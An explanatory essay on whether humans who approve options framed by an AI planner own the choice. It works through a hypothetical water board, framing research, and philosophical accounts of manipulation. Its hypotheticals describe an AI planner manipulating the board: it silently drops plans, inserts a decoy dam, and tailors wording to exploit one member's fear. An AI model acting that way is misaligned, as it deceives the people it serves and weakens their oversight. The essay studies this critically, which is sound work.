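# Whether approving an option framed by an AI makes a human the author of the choice

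## What happens between an AI's proposal and a human's approval?

An AI planner searches for ways to reach a goal and presents some of them as a menu of options to a person, who then decides. Approval means accepting one of these options, though the term also covers accepting or refusing a single proposed option. Once a person approves a plan, others usually call it that person's choice. A person is the author of a choice if it is theirs to claim and to answer for, and philosophical accounts differ on what this requires.

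In some workplaces, humans already routinely choose from options proposed by AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a preprint on the building of a language model of that name, analyzes 769 task records from the 56 people who took part. In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern, at 55.4%, was that an AI agent proposed and a human selected. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of those decisions and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. These figures come from participants' own accounts of a single project, and "selected" could mean a careful comparison or a glance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the human in this role the "approver". This is the fourth of five levels, just before the observer, who can only monitor the agent and press an emergency switch. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as one of the open problems for the approver level.

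### From a goal to a dam

In a hypothetical case, a regional water board asks an AI planner for the cheapest way to secure its water supply to 2050. The planner finds 400 feasible plans and shows the board three: a dam, a desalination plant and a pipeline from a neighbouring river. It ranks the dam first. The board reads the three descriptions, asks some questions and approves the dam.

Before it can search, the planner has to turn the board's sentence into something it can compute. "Secure" becomes, say, enough water in 19 years out of 20. "Cost" becomes what the board itself will spend on building and running the works, which leaves out the farmland that a reservoir would flood. The board wrote neither definition. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) sorts the uses of language models in 113 papers on human decision-making into 17 roles, and calls the model a "formalizer"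 when it turns a problem into variables, constraints and formulas. Only three of the 113 papers used a model that way, but any planner that takes its goal in ordinary language has to do the same work. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the institutional version, in which need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes a final decision.

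At this stage the board can see only its own request, unless the planner lists its assumptions. Programmers who work with AI agents face the same problem. According to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), they hand over design decisions to the agent, often without realizing it. Aporia is an experimental tool that makes those decisions visible. It asks the programmer design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each answer into tests of the agent's code. In a study with 14 programmers, this kept programmer and agent aligned. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the interpretation step is hidden mostly because nobody has built a way to show it.

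The planner then generates candidate plans, checks each against its constraints and finds 400 that pass. It drops 397 of them. Many of these are no loss, since they cost more than some other plan and deliver less. But suppose that one of the 397 is a programme of leak repair and water metering. The planner calculates that it costs 3% more than the dam, though it would be cheaper if anyone counted the farmland. The planner drops it because it marks down plans with many small works as hard to manage, a consideration the board never raised. The board sees neither the plan nor the rule that removed it, and at most learns that 400 plans passed.

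Someone has to narrow the options, because no board will read 400 plans. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond nudges*, suggest starting with four or five options, none plainly worse than another, and offering more to anyone who asks. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) provides direct evidence that an AI can help with the narrowing. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, some alone and others choosing from a set of actions that an AI agent had narrowed. Players with the narrowed set did about 30% better than those who played alone and a little over 2% better than the agent itself, although the agent was far better than unaided players. So a person can still add something when choosing from options narrowed by a stronger player. But the game had a score that defined success, whereas part of what the water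 board should be deciding is whether the flooded valley counts against a plan.

The planner next writes a description of each surviving plan, chooses which figures to include and puts the plans in order. The board sees this text and almost nothing else. The text also depends on the role the designers gave the planner. When Chappidi and colleagues gave language models different roles on real clinical cases, the role could change the models' outputs. A planner told to apply fixed criteria might describe the same dam to the board quite differently from one told to argue against the leading option.

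At the approval stage, the board can accept a plan, refuse all three, or ask the planner for more. In the *Atria Dawn* records, people declined to use only 1.0% of 627 main AI outputs, but 56.5% went through substantive revision. In three quarters of the revised cases, the AI made the changes after human feedback. Sending a plan back therefore gives a person more say over the result, but doesn't necessarily let them see more of how it was produced.

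### How a description can change a choice

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Both statements describe the same outcomes, but people tend to find surgery more attractive when they hear the first. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by how someone describes the same facts.

The best-known evidence comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), an experiment with 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures that respondents read:

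| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

One group read only how many patients survived, and another read only how many died. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients. The result violates a principle Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, which holds that a person's preference should not depend on which of two descriptions they hear if, on reflection, they would recognise both as the same problem.

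An AI planner that can ask for approval of a plan in parts can frame the decision by how it groups the choices, as well as by how it words them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those picks amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When the experimenters presented the options already added together, people always chose the better pair. A board that approves the dam, the access road and the financing as three separate items could make the same kind of mistake without realizing it had been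 steered.

The surgical example may show less than it seems to. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, points to a systematic review of 40 framing studies, most of them about hypothetical choices. The review confirmed the effect for consent to surgery but found no evidence of one for medication or immunization, or where researchers studied real decisions. Gigerenzer also denies that responding to the wording is a mistake. Patients most need to know what happens without the operation. Neither "90% survive" nor "10% die" tells them, but a speaker's choice of words can hint at the answer. In experiments where fewer patients survived without surgery, 80 to 94% of participants described the surgery by its survival rate. A patient who hears "90% survive" and leans towards surgery may therefore be making a sensible guess about what the surgeon thinks. That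 defence works as long as the speaker picks words the way people ordinarily do. If an AI planner's designers have tuned its wording to win approvals, the hint is worthless, and the board can't easily tell whether they have.

Framing is one part of choice architecture, which is how options are presented to people, including their order, default, emphasis and wording. Thaler and Sunstein (2008) introduced the term in *Nudge*. They call anyone who organizes how options are presented a choice architect, including doctors, salespeople and ballot designers. They hold that no design is neutral, because options have to be arranged somehow. The food in a cafeteria, for example, has to be put in some order. Johnson and colleagues agree, and divide the architect's tools into those for deciding what to present and those for deciding how to describe it.

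Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any part of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Listing the dam first is a nudge by this test. Leaving out the other 397 plans fits the definition poorly, because although the planner has not forbidden leak repair, the board cannot choose a plan it has never heard of. If one click opened the full list, with the reason for each rejection, the pruning would come close to a nudge. If the planner keeps no list, the board has no easy way to recover the missing plans.

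None of this settles whether the planner did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) leaves open whether the surgeon's choice of words is manipulation, meaning influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It adds that even plain information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include. The question matters in medicine because, according to the entry, most medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. The water board's approval must serve some of the same purposes as a patient's consent, as well as others.

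### Ownership, responsibility and legitimacy

When the board approves the dam, people expect its vote to do three things. The first is to make the choice the board's own, meaning that it expresses the board's ends and reasons. This ownership is one part of authorship. The second is to make the board responsible, in the sense that residents of the flooded valley can properly demand its reasons (philosophers call this answerability). The third is to make the decision legitimate, so that the people subject to it have reason to accept it as binding.

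A vote can achieve some of these without the others. Suppose the members approve the dam without having read the descriptions. The residents can still demand reasons from them, and "the planner ranked it first" will not satisfy anyone, but it is hard to say that the dam expresses the members' ends. Or suppose the members have studied everything and want the dam wholeheartedly, but the law reserves decisions about reservoirs to a regional assembly. The choice is theirs and they must answer for it, but it does not bind the valley. Finally, suppose the board has full authority, holds public hearings and follows the voting rules, but every member would have preferred leak repair had it been an option. Residents may well have reason to accept that vote, even though it does not express what the board wanted.

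These distinctions matter because of the popular view that humans should set the ends and AI should find the means. The view has some basis in practice. In the *Atria Dawn* project, AI agents put forward the option in only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope. But even if ends can be fixed before anyone looks at means, which critics deny, the board gave the planner only a goal, and its approval has to connect that goal to a particular dam in a particular valley. If the board does not own the choice, the dam may serve an end introduced by the planner's definitions, such as keeping the board's costs low. The valley's farmers also need someone who answers for the flooding, and the board's mandate to secure the water supply gives them no reason to accept this way of securing it unless the approval itself has some standing.

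### What an AI planner changes

People could carry out every step of this sequence. A minister picks from three options in a memo that civil servants wrote. A patient hears about the treatments a surgeon thinks worth mentioning. The water board could have hired a firm of engineers, who would have interpreted the brief, discarded most of their ideas and written up three. Anyone who thinks the planner's shortlist deprives the board of authorship has to explain why the engineers' shortlist would not, or accept that people have long been losing authorship to their advisers.

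Relying on an AI may still differ in degree from relying on a firm of engineers, and scale is the easiest difference to measure. Among 22 people on the *Atria Dawn* project, the median number of agent actions for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, so each human decision covered more work that no human had done. In a firm of engineers, by contrast, someone usually remembers a discarded plan and can discuss it.

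Tailoring is another difference. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. He argues that websites and apps already do this, with algorithms increasingly fitting both the options and the way they appear to the individual. In one of his examples, a fitness app detected that a user had taken fewer steps than usual and showed a list of healthy work habits that included an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Good human advisers also adjust to their clients, but for only a few people at a time and with far less data. A planner could give the board's treasurer a page about interest rates and the member from the valley a page about construction jobs, and the two might never compare them.

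The gap in ability is harder to judge. *Atria Dawn* reports that each decision in the project came to depend on a longer chain of agent work than one person could inspect closely, and it warns that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Patients also depend on surgeons whose work they cannot check, but they can ask another surgeon, and a board that doubts its engineers' estimate can hire other engineers. If no engineer can follow the AI planner's model, the board can only ask another AI planner. That check is weaker than it looks if the two systems share blind spots, a risk that *Atria Dawn* also raises for groups of agents working together.

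## When does presenting options become manipulation?

Every menu of options steers its readers a little, but few people would call all such steering manipulation. They usually keep the word for cases in which someone gets a particular answer out of them by a method they would object to, and philosophers disagree about what makes a method objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions into three families: influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. The choice of definition matters to the water board because the same menu can be manipulative under one definition but not another.

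### Influence that the target cannot see

Someone who wants to change another person's decision can change the options or change how the person understands them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who goes home. The argument and the pay are persuasion, and the threat is coercion. In all three cases, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. Susser and colleagues define manipulation, by contrast, as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and claim that it deprives people of authorship over their actions.

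In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call an influence hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. An influence can't count as hidden merely because the target hasn't noticed it, since nobody knows every cause of their choices. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, had objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. For example, must a government that orders frightening pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues answer no, because an ordinary smoker can tell why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the pictures, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the smoker's reasonable assumption about their purpose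 would be false, and the same pictures would be manipulative.

An influence can be visible while its purpose is hidden. The water board can see that the planner ranked the dam first, and its members will assume that the ranking reflects cost and reliability. If the planner's supplier had a deal with a dam builder, the ranking would be a hidden influence even though the members could see it.

Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Some of these are common to nearly everyone, such as susceptibility to framing, while others are specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. The shorter paper includes exploiting such weaknesses in its definition of manipulation, while the longer one treats it as the usual means and holds that, strictly, the influence only has to be hidden. Both papers agree that people can manipulate others with true statements.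 The state of Minnesota once told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping the other 10% would follow. Susser and colleagues call this "plausibly manipulative" because its purpose may have been hidden, even though the figure was true. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because people understand the labels' purpose and use them to deliberate.

The best case for the view that manipulation doesn't require false beliefs or a worse decision is about a person who loves martinis. She plans to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles on the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink, unaware that her friends posted them to influence her. Everything she read may have been true, and her decision improved by her own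 standards. If she found out later, though, she would probably feel that her friends had manipulated her. A definition that requires either condition has trouble explaining why.

Any such definition is hard to apply to a vote in practice. Manipulation, like deception, has to succeed, so an accuser would need to show that the influence affected the decision, and evidence of that is often unavailable. Susser and colleagues therefore turn to manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This helps the water board because an auditor can inspect a menu for such strategies without knowing how the members would have voted on a different menu.

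Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be covert. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the aim nor the method, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice hinted that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Commentators often treat the advertisement as a paradigm case of manipulation, although its appeal to fear is hard to describe as covert.

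In their shorter paper, Susser and colleagues reply that an overt guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one. Someone who keeps trying this is manipulative, but has not manipulated anyone who saw through it. In the longer paper, they also argue that an open influence is coercion if people cannot resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if they can resist it but don't. In both cases, people still make the decision themselves.

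The reply about failed concealment applies to a parent who pretends to be merely mentioning old sacrifices, but not to the teenager, who never tried to conceal anything. The dilemma covers the teenager only if open nagging isn't manipulation, which many people will find harder to accept than the definition being defended. The same issue could arise for the water board. A planner that resubmitted the dam at every meeting until the members gave in would be hiding nothing, so on this account it would not be manipulating them.

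Noggle also points out that the definition omits manipulation that changes the target's situation rather than their state of mind. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the officer admits him. Smith misled the police, but he got the officer to admit him by leaving no viable alternative. Legislators do something similar when they attach an amendment so unappealing that a bill's supporters vote the bill down. An older definition by the political theorist Alan Ware (1981) covers some manipulation of this kind, because it includes restricting someone's alternatives, or withholding information about them, in ways the person does not know about or understand. If somebody had programmed the planner to drop leak repair quietly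 so that the dam would be chosen, Ware's definition would apply directly.

### Falling short of an ideal

Robert Noggle had offered a different definition in 1996, and it has shaped much of the later debate. He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person believes there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator intentionally moves a lever away from its ideal setting or keeps it from getting closer. Attention can also fall short of the ideal when a person dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The definition therefore covers many of the ways a planner might present options, since a list of true statements can still leave the board thinking mostly about construction jobs.

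Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, fits the definition closely because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. The definition also covers open guilt trips, provided the guilt is excessive, so it handles a standard counterexample better than defining manipulation as hidden influence does.

Critics reply that Noggle's definition covers too much. Susser and colleagues change the martini story so that the friends, who want company in their drinking, parade fine martinis in front of her. She knows exactly what they are doing, struggles with herself and takes one. Her desire has moved away from its ideal, so this counts as manipulation under Noggle's definition. Susser and colleagues disagree, because she made the choice herself, however weakly. Noggle, however, counts open temptation as a clear case of manipulation and gives the example of Satan tempting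 Christ in the wilderness. The two sides disagree about the cases that each would use to test the other's definition, so more examples of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter.

An account of manipulation must also specify whose ideals count, and Noggle chose the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for every emotion, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He rejected the target's ideals because an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether she was manipulating. His choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, in which speakers assert what they believe to be false. Werner (2024) states this view precisely in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*: A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would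 to what A considers ideal for R at the time.

Werner then shows that the definition excludes some harmful influence by people whose ideals are sincere but warped. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student with elaborate condescension to make her afraid and unable to think clearly. The principal believes that fear and submission are ideal for her, so by the definition he doesn't manipulate her. Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests, can likewise lie to people and frighten them without manipulating them. Under the definition, innocent acts can also be manipulative. If the principal treats the student with respect and teaches her something out of professional habit, he manipulates her, because he moves her away from what he considers ideal.

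Werner also doubts that the definition can guide even an influencer's own conscience. A conscientious influencer has to ask what is ideal for the other person, and she could answer by imagining herself in that person's place with her own values, or by taking on the person's values entirely. Her own values may have little bearing on what is good for the other person, but if she adopts the other person's values, her own ideals no longer decide the matter. The definition does not specify how far she should move from her own values toward the other person's.

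Noggle later proposed keeping the influencer's standard for judging individuals and using objective standards for public policy. Werner objects that nothing then connects the two uses of the word "manipulation". He also rejects a purely objective standard, since it would imply that one person manipulates another by moving her towards an ideal that both sincerely hold after careful reflection. A supplier of AI planners could sincerely believe that boards are best off when they approve the top-ranked plan and stop worrying, and build a planner that soothes them accordingly. By the 1996 definition, that would not be manipulation.

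### Can one definition cover both tricks and pressure?

Defining manipulation as trickery covers Iago but not the nagging teenager, who may plant no faulty belief. Rudinow dealt with this in 1978 by defining manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This two-part definition fits the cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for such different things.

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. On his Mistake Account, all ordinary manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced fear. In manipulative pressure, it is an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgement. A parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the nagging has made that mistake. The 1996 paper had already mentioned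 weakness of will as a way desires can fall short, and the newer account uses it to define pressure and trickery in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Noggle's explanation of pressure is convincing, and refers readers to Shlomo Cohen's book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). One of the entry's examples, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, may not fit the explanation. A patient is not convinced that a drug is the best course, but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor and agreeing should improve their relationship. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation. But the patient may have decided that the relationship was a good enough reason to take the drug, in which case there was no weakness of will. Noggle would then have to find some other mistake or deny that the doctor manipulated the patient.

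The dispute is ongoing. In *Manipulation: A Debate*, De Marco and Davies announced an issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen each present a view and respond to the other. Commentaries by four more authors were to follow in March 2027.

### Reflection, reasons and law

In 2016 Sunstein called an influence manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree. It also need not be hidden, so an open appeal to fear can qualify, although Sunstein thinks most manipulation is hidden.

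The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition causes a problem, which Susser and colleagues show with one of his own examples. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were right to trick the kidnapper, they appealed to his powers of reflection as much as they should have, which seems sufficient. By the definition, then, they did not manipulate him, but Sunstein wants to be able to say that they did and were right to. A later version, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), drops the word and describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This avoids asking how much engagement is enough, though people can disagree just as easily about what respect requires.

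Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, a book with the same main title as Noggle's, no longer looks for a definition that covers everything. He doubts that any single definition will do and offers two accounts, which he intends to capture important cases without exhausting the subject. He also separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong, since a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of the patient's health. His test cases are mostly commercial or political. In one, a property company gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly price, although electricity, water, repairs and upkeep will cost them a lot. In another, a city makes clean energy the default, and customers can opt out to save money.

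Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, argues that societies protect people from fraud and deception but offer no legal safeguard against manipulation, which can drain people's money and waste their time. He proposes an enforceable right against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, so long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. A judge applying a law against burying key terms in fine print wouldn't need to decide whether teenagers manipulate their parents, but would need to decide how much burying is too much, and "respect" for deliberation gives only a starting point for that decision.

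Massimo Renzo, in 2025 work described in the same entry, also focuses on reasoning but says more exactly how it goes wrong. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they fall short, whether by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits the person's ability to reason rather than bypassing it.

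The main strength of Renzo's account is the part about wrong reasons. Suppose a board member has excellent reasons to approve the dam, but approves it because the planner has led her to expect her colleagues' contempt if she refuses. Even though she voted for the right plan, and even if the planner hid nothing about its methods, Renzo can explain what is wrong with how it got her vote. The martini drinker whose friends posted the calorie articles is a harder case for him. The articles gave her true and relevant reasons not to drink, and she responded to them. Unless her friends' secrecy itself counts as interference, Renzo's definition seems not to count them as manipulators, whereas Susser and colleagues think they obviously are.

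The Stanford entry raises the more general difficulty that there are several kinds of reason. Moral reasons can conflict with prudential ones, and the reasons a person has can differ from the ones they know about. The water board has a duty to keep its spending down and moral reasons to care about the farmers in the valley, and its members have personal reasons to want re-election. A menu that helps them respond to one of these reasons may distract them from another.

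### A concept without sharp edges

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, a chapter of the book already mentioned, Cohen (2025) suspects that trying to define manipulation is a mistake. Cohen reviews how people influence one another and finds that argument and other kinds of influence are often aspects of the same act. For instance, a confident voice may convey that the speaker has good evidence. If so, we can't identify manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion.

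In place of a definition, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with cases that resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person as if they were a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor apt:

- the influencer intends to operate the person in this way
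- the influence works by getting into the target's head
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- it is not transparent
- it has effects that the target does not want
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

No particular set of these features is necessary and sufficient for manipulation, and most come in degrees. Nagging can therefore be manipulation even though it is done openly, if it has enough of the other features.

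A drawback of Cohen's account is that it draws no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. A board that wanted to forbid manipulative menus would get a list of warning signs from Cohen but no rule about how many make a menu manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, without a clear boundary, we can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

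Cohen (2026), in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also thinks that manipulation is often harmless and "not even typically bad". Someone who uses a little charm to calm a nervous guest is manipulating by his standards, and social life would be worse without such charm. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. He argues that manipulation as such is not wrong because none of the features that might make it wrong (deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy) is present in every case.

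This conclusion depends on how broadly he uses the word "manipulation". If charm at a dinner party counts, then much manipulation is harmless. The Stanford entry replies that people usually say "manipulation" partly to criticise, and that under a neutral definition we still have to explain why the bad cases are bad. Cohen's view is still a useful warning for anyone judging a menu, because showing that a planner manipulated the board would not by itself show that the planner wronged the board.

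### Four menus for the water board

Suppose the planner's designers built it to win approval for whichever plan it ranks first, their methods work, and every statement on the menu is true. (If nobody intended the effect, Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, but Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation as negligent influence, might.) The designers could win that approval in four ways.

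An AI can present an option with selective emphasis. For example, the description of the dam opens with its low cost to the board and the construction jobs it will bring, while the flooded farmland appears only in an appendix.

The planner replaces the pipeline with a **decoy**, a second dam that costs more than the first and stores less water. It expects nobody to choose this plan and includes it to make the first dam look good by comparison.

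The approval form arrives with the dam's box ticked by default. Members can read in a note that the planner ticks its top-ranked plan, and they can quickly change the selection.

The planner tailors the wording of the menu to one member. She represents a town that ran out of water in an earlier drought, and the planner has learned from her emails that she dreads it happening again. Her copy opens with an account of dry taps and queues at standpipes that no other copy contains.

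None of these philosophers discusses the water board. The table applies their definitions to it.

| Account | Selective emphasis | Decoy | Default | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes, if members could not easily detect the steering | Yes | No, if the note is honest and complete | Yes, and the most worrying of the four |
| Noggle | Yes, if the farmland deserved more attention | Yes, if the dam seems better than it is | Only if members keep the tick by mistake or against their better judgement | Only if it makes her fear exceed the risk or crowd out more relevant matters |
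| Sunstein | Yes, if it buries what members need for a reflective choice | Probably | Unclear, since it permits reflection without prompting it | Probably |
| Renzo | Yes, if the farmland gives the board a reason | Yes, even if the dam is the best plan | Only if its purpose is to stop members from weighing the plans | Yes, if its purpose is to have her vote out of fear and not on the merits |
| Cohen | To some degree | To a high degree | Hardly | Very close to a clear case |

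The accounts come closest to agreeing about the decoy. A worse dam gives the board no reason to prefer the better one over desalination, and including it helps only if the members don't notice its effect. The designers still have a possible defence, because the board might learn something from a more expensive dam about how costs vary with the site. If the planner included it for that purpose and said so, the objection would largely disappear.

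Most of the accounts lean towards saying that the open default is not manipulative, but for different reasons. For Susser and colleagues, the reason is the note. Without it, the ticked box would resemble fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, which they consider plausibly manipulative because it influences people without their awareness. The note matters less for Noggle. A member who thinks desalination is better, but leaves the tick in place because changing it feels like making a fuss, has acted against her own judgement. If the designers counted on that, the Mistake Account can treat the default as manipulation even if the note is honest.

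Whether selective emphasis is manipulative depends on what the board should care about, which people can dispute. If only the board's own costs matter, it is reasonable to put the farmland in an appendix. If the board ought to care about the farmers, the menu has drawn its attention away from something important. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the answer depends on the designers' own beliefs, so sincere indifference to farmland would excuse them. The objective standard he later suggested for public policy would not excuse them, and Renzo's account gives no answer until someone decides which reasons the board has. Two people could therefore agree on the definition and on every fact about the planner but still disagree about whether it manipulated anyone.

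The sharpest disagreement is over the tuned page. If the region does face a serious risk of drought, and the account of dry taps leaves the member exactly as afraid as the risk warrants, then the page isn't manipulative by Noggle's definition. It has her thinking about what the board exists to prevent, just as a vivid and accurate picture of the dangers of smoking need not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues object that someone has used a private fear to steer her without her knowledge, and they would object just as much if the page led her to an excellent decision.

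The remedy depends on what makes the menu manipulative. If the problem is secrecy, the board can require the planner to give every member the same menu, with a note explaining why each option is included and why it appears where it does. This rule would expose a decoy option and prevent the planner from tailoring pages to individual members. It would not stop the planner from openly exaggerating the risk of drought to frighten every member equally. To object to that menu, someone has to judge how frightened the board ought to be, and a board that relies on the planner to estimate the risk has no independent standard for that judgment.

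## Can framing be manipulative if it is unavoidable or unintended?

Suppose the valley's farmers complain that the planner manipulated the water board. The planner's supplier could answer that every description of a dam favours one side, so a deliberate slant is no worse than an accidental one. It could also answer that an AI has no intentions and therefore cannot manipulate anyone. These defences are hard to reconcile, since the first assumes that somebody chose the wording on purpose and the second that nobody did. But each starts from a plausible premise, and either would clear the planner if it worked.

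### Someone has to choose the wording

The first defence comes from the debate about nudges. Thaler and Sunstein hold that no design is neutral. In their example, a cafeteria manager will influence what customers eat wherever she puts the food, so she may as well do it for their benefit. Sunstein concludes in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because even nature and the weather nudge people. He makes the same case in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025).

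Sunstein still thinks people can reasonably object to particular nudges, and in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) he accepts that some are wrong because their designers have illicit ends. The supplier needs a stronger claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to some defenders of nudges. They argue that a physician who deliberately chooses whether to mention survival or death first is not being manipulative, because one of them has to come first.

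The encyclopedia responds with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview, on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Just as the doors close, he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the train, which makes the rival late for his interview. Jones couldn't have avoided bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

The story shows that using an influence on purpose isn't justified merely because something like it would have happened anyway, but it doesn't show that all deliberate framing is wrong. Jones's bump is objectionable partly because he gains from it at his rival's expense. Few people would mind if he had used the crowding to steer a dozing passenger out at the stop she had asked for. Jones could also have stood still and left the bumps to chance. The planner doesn't have that option, because it has to describe the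 dam somehow. If it has learned which of two descriptions wins more votes, it could toss a coin between them, but that wouldn't help the board understand the dam.

The planner may therefore choose a frame, and the objection must be about why it chose that one. The planner might mention the flooded farmland first because the board is likely to overlook it, or the low cost first because that wins votes.

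The defence also exaggerates how much of framing's influence is unavoidable. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects of any size. He argues that for many choices, a large class of equivalent wordings produces roughly the same results. Some effects also weaken with experience. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but experienced traders do this less. Every choice comes in some frame, but it doesn't follow that every frame changes the outcome.

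Defaults are harder to escape. An employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose. The third arrangement has no default, but it forces people to deal with a form, and nobody could live with a forced choice about everything. Koralus accepts this, but he objects to Sunstein's broad use of "choice architecture", which covers gusts of wind and moonlit nights as well as forms that a government team designed. Many old cities grew up without a plan, and calling their street layouts "urban planning" would not show that planning is inevitable. A review of Sunstein and Thaler's work in The New York Review of Books similarly distinguishes the structure that choices always have, whether by design or at random, from nudging, which is the self-conscious design of that structure.

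The supplier would therefore have to defend its particular wording. If ten accurate descriptions of the dam would each have won about the same number of votes, and the planner used an eleventh that won far more, the fact that it had to describe the dam somehow doesn't explain why it chose that description.

### Can a planner manipulate without meaning to?

People sometimes manipulate each other without realizing it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend the presents to make them feel guilty, but they do, and it seems natural to call her generosity manipulative. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not be aware of this aim.

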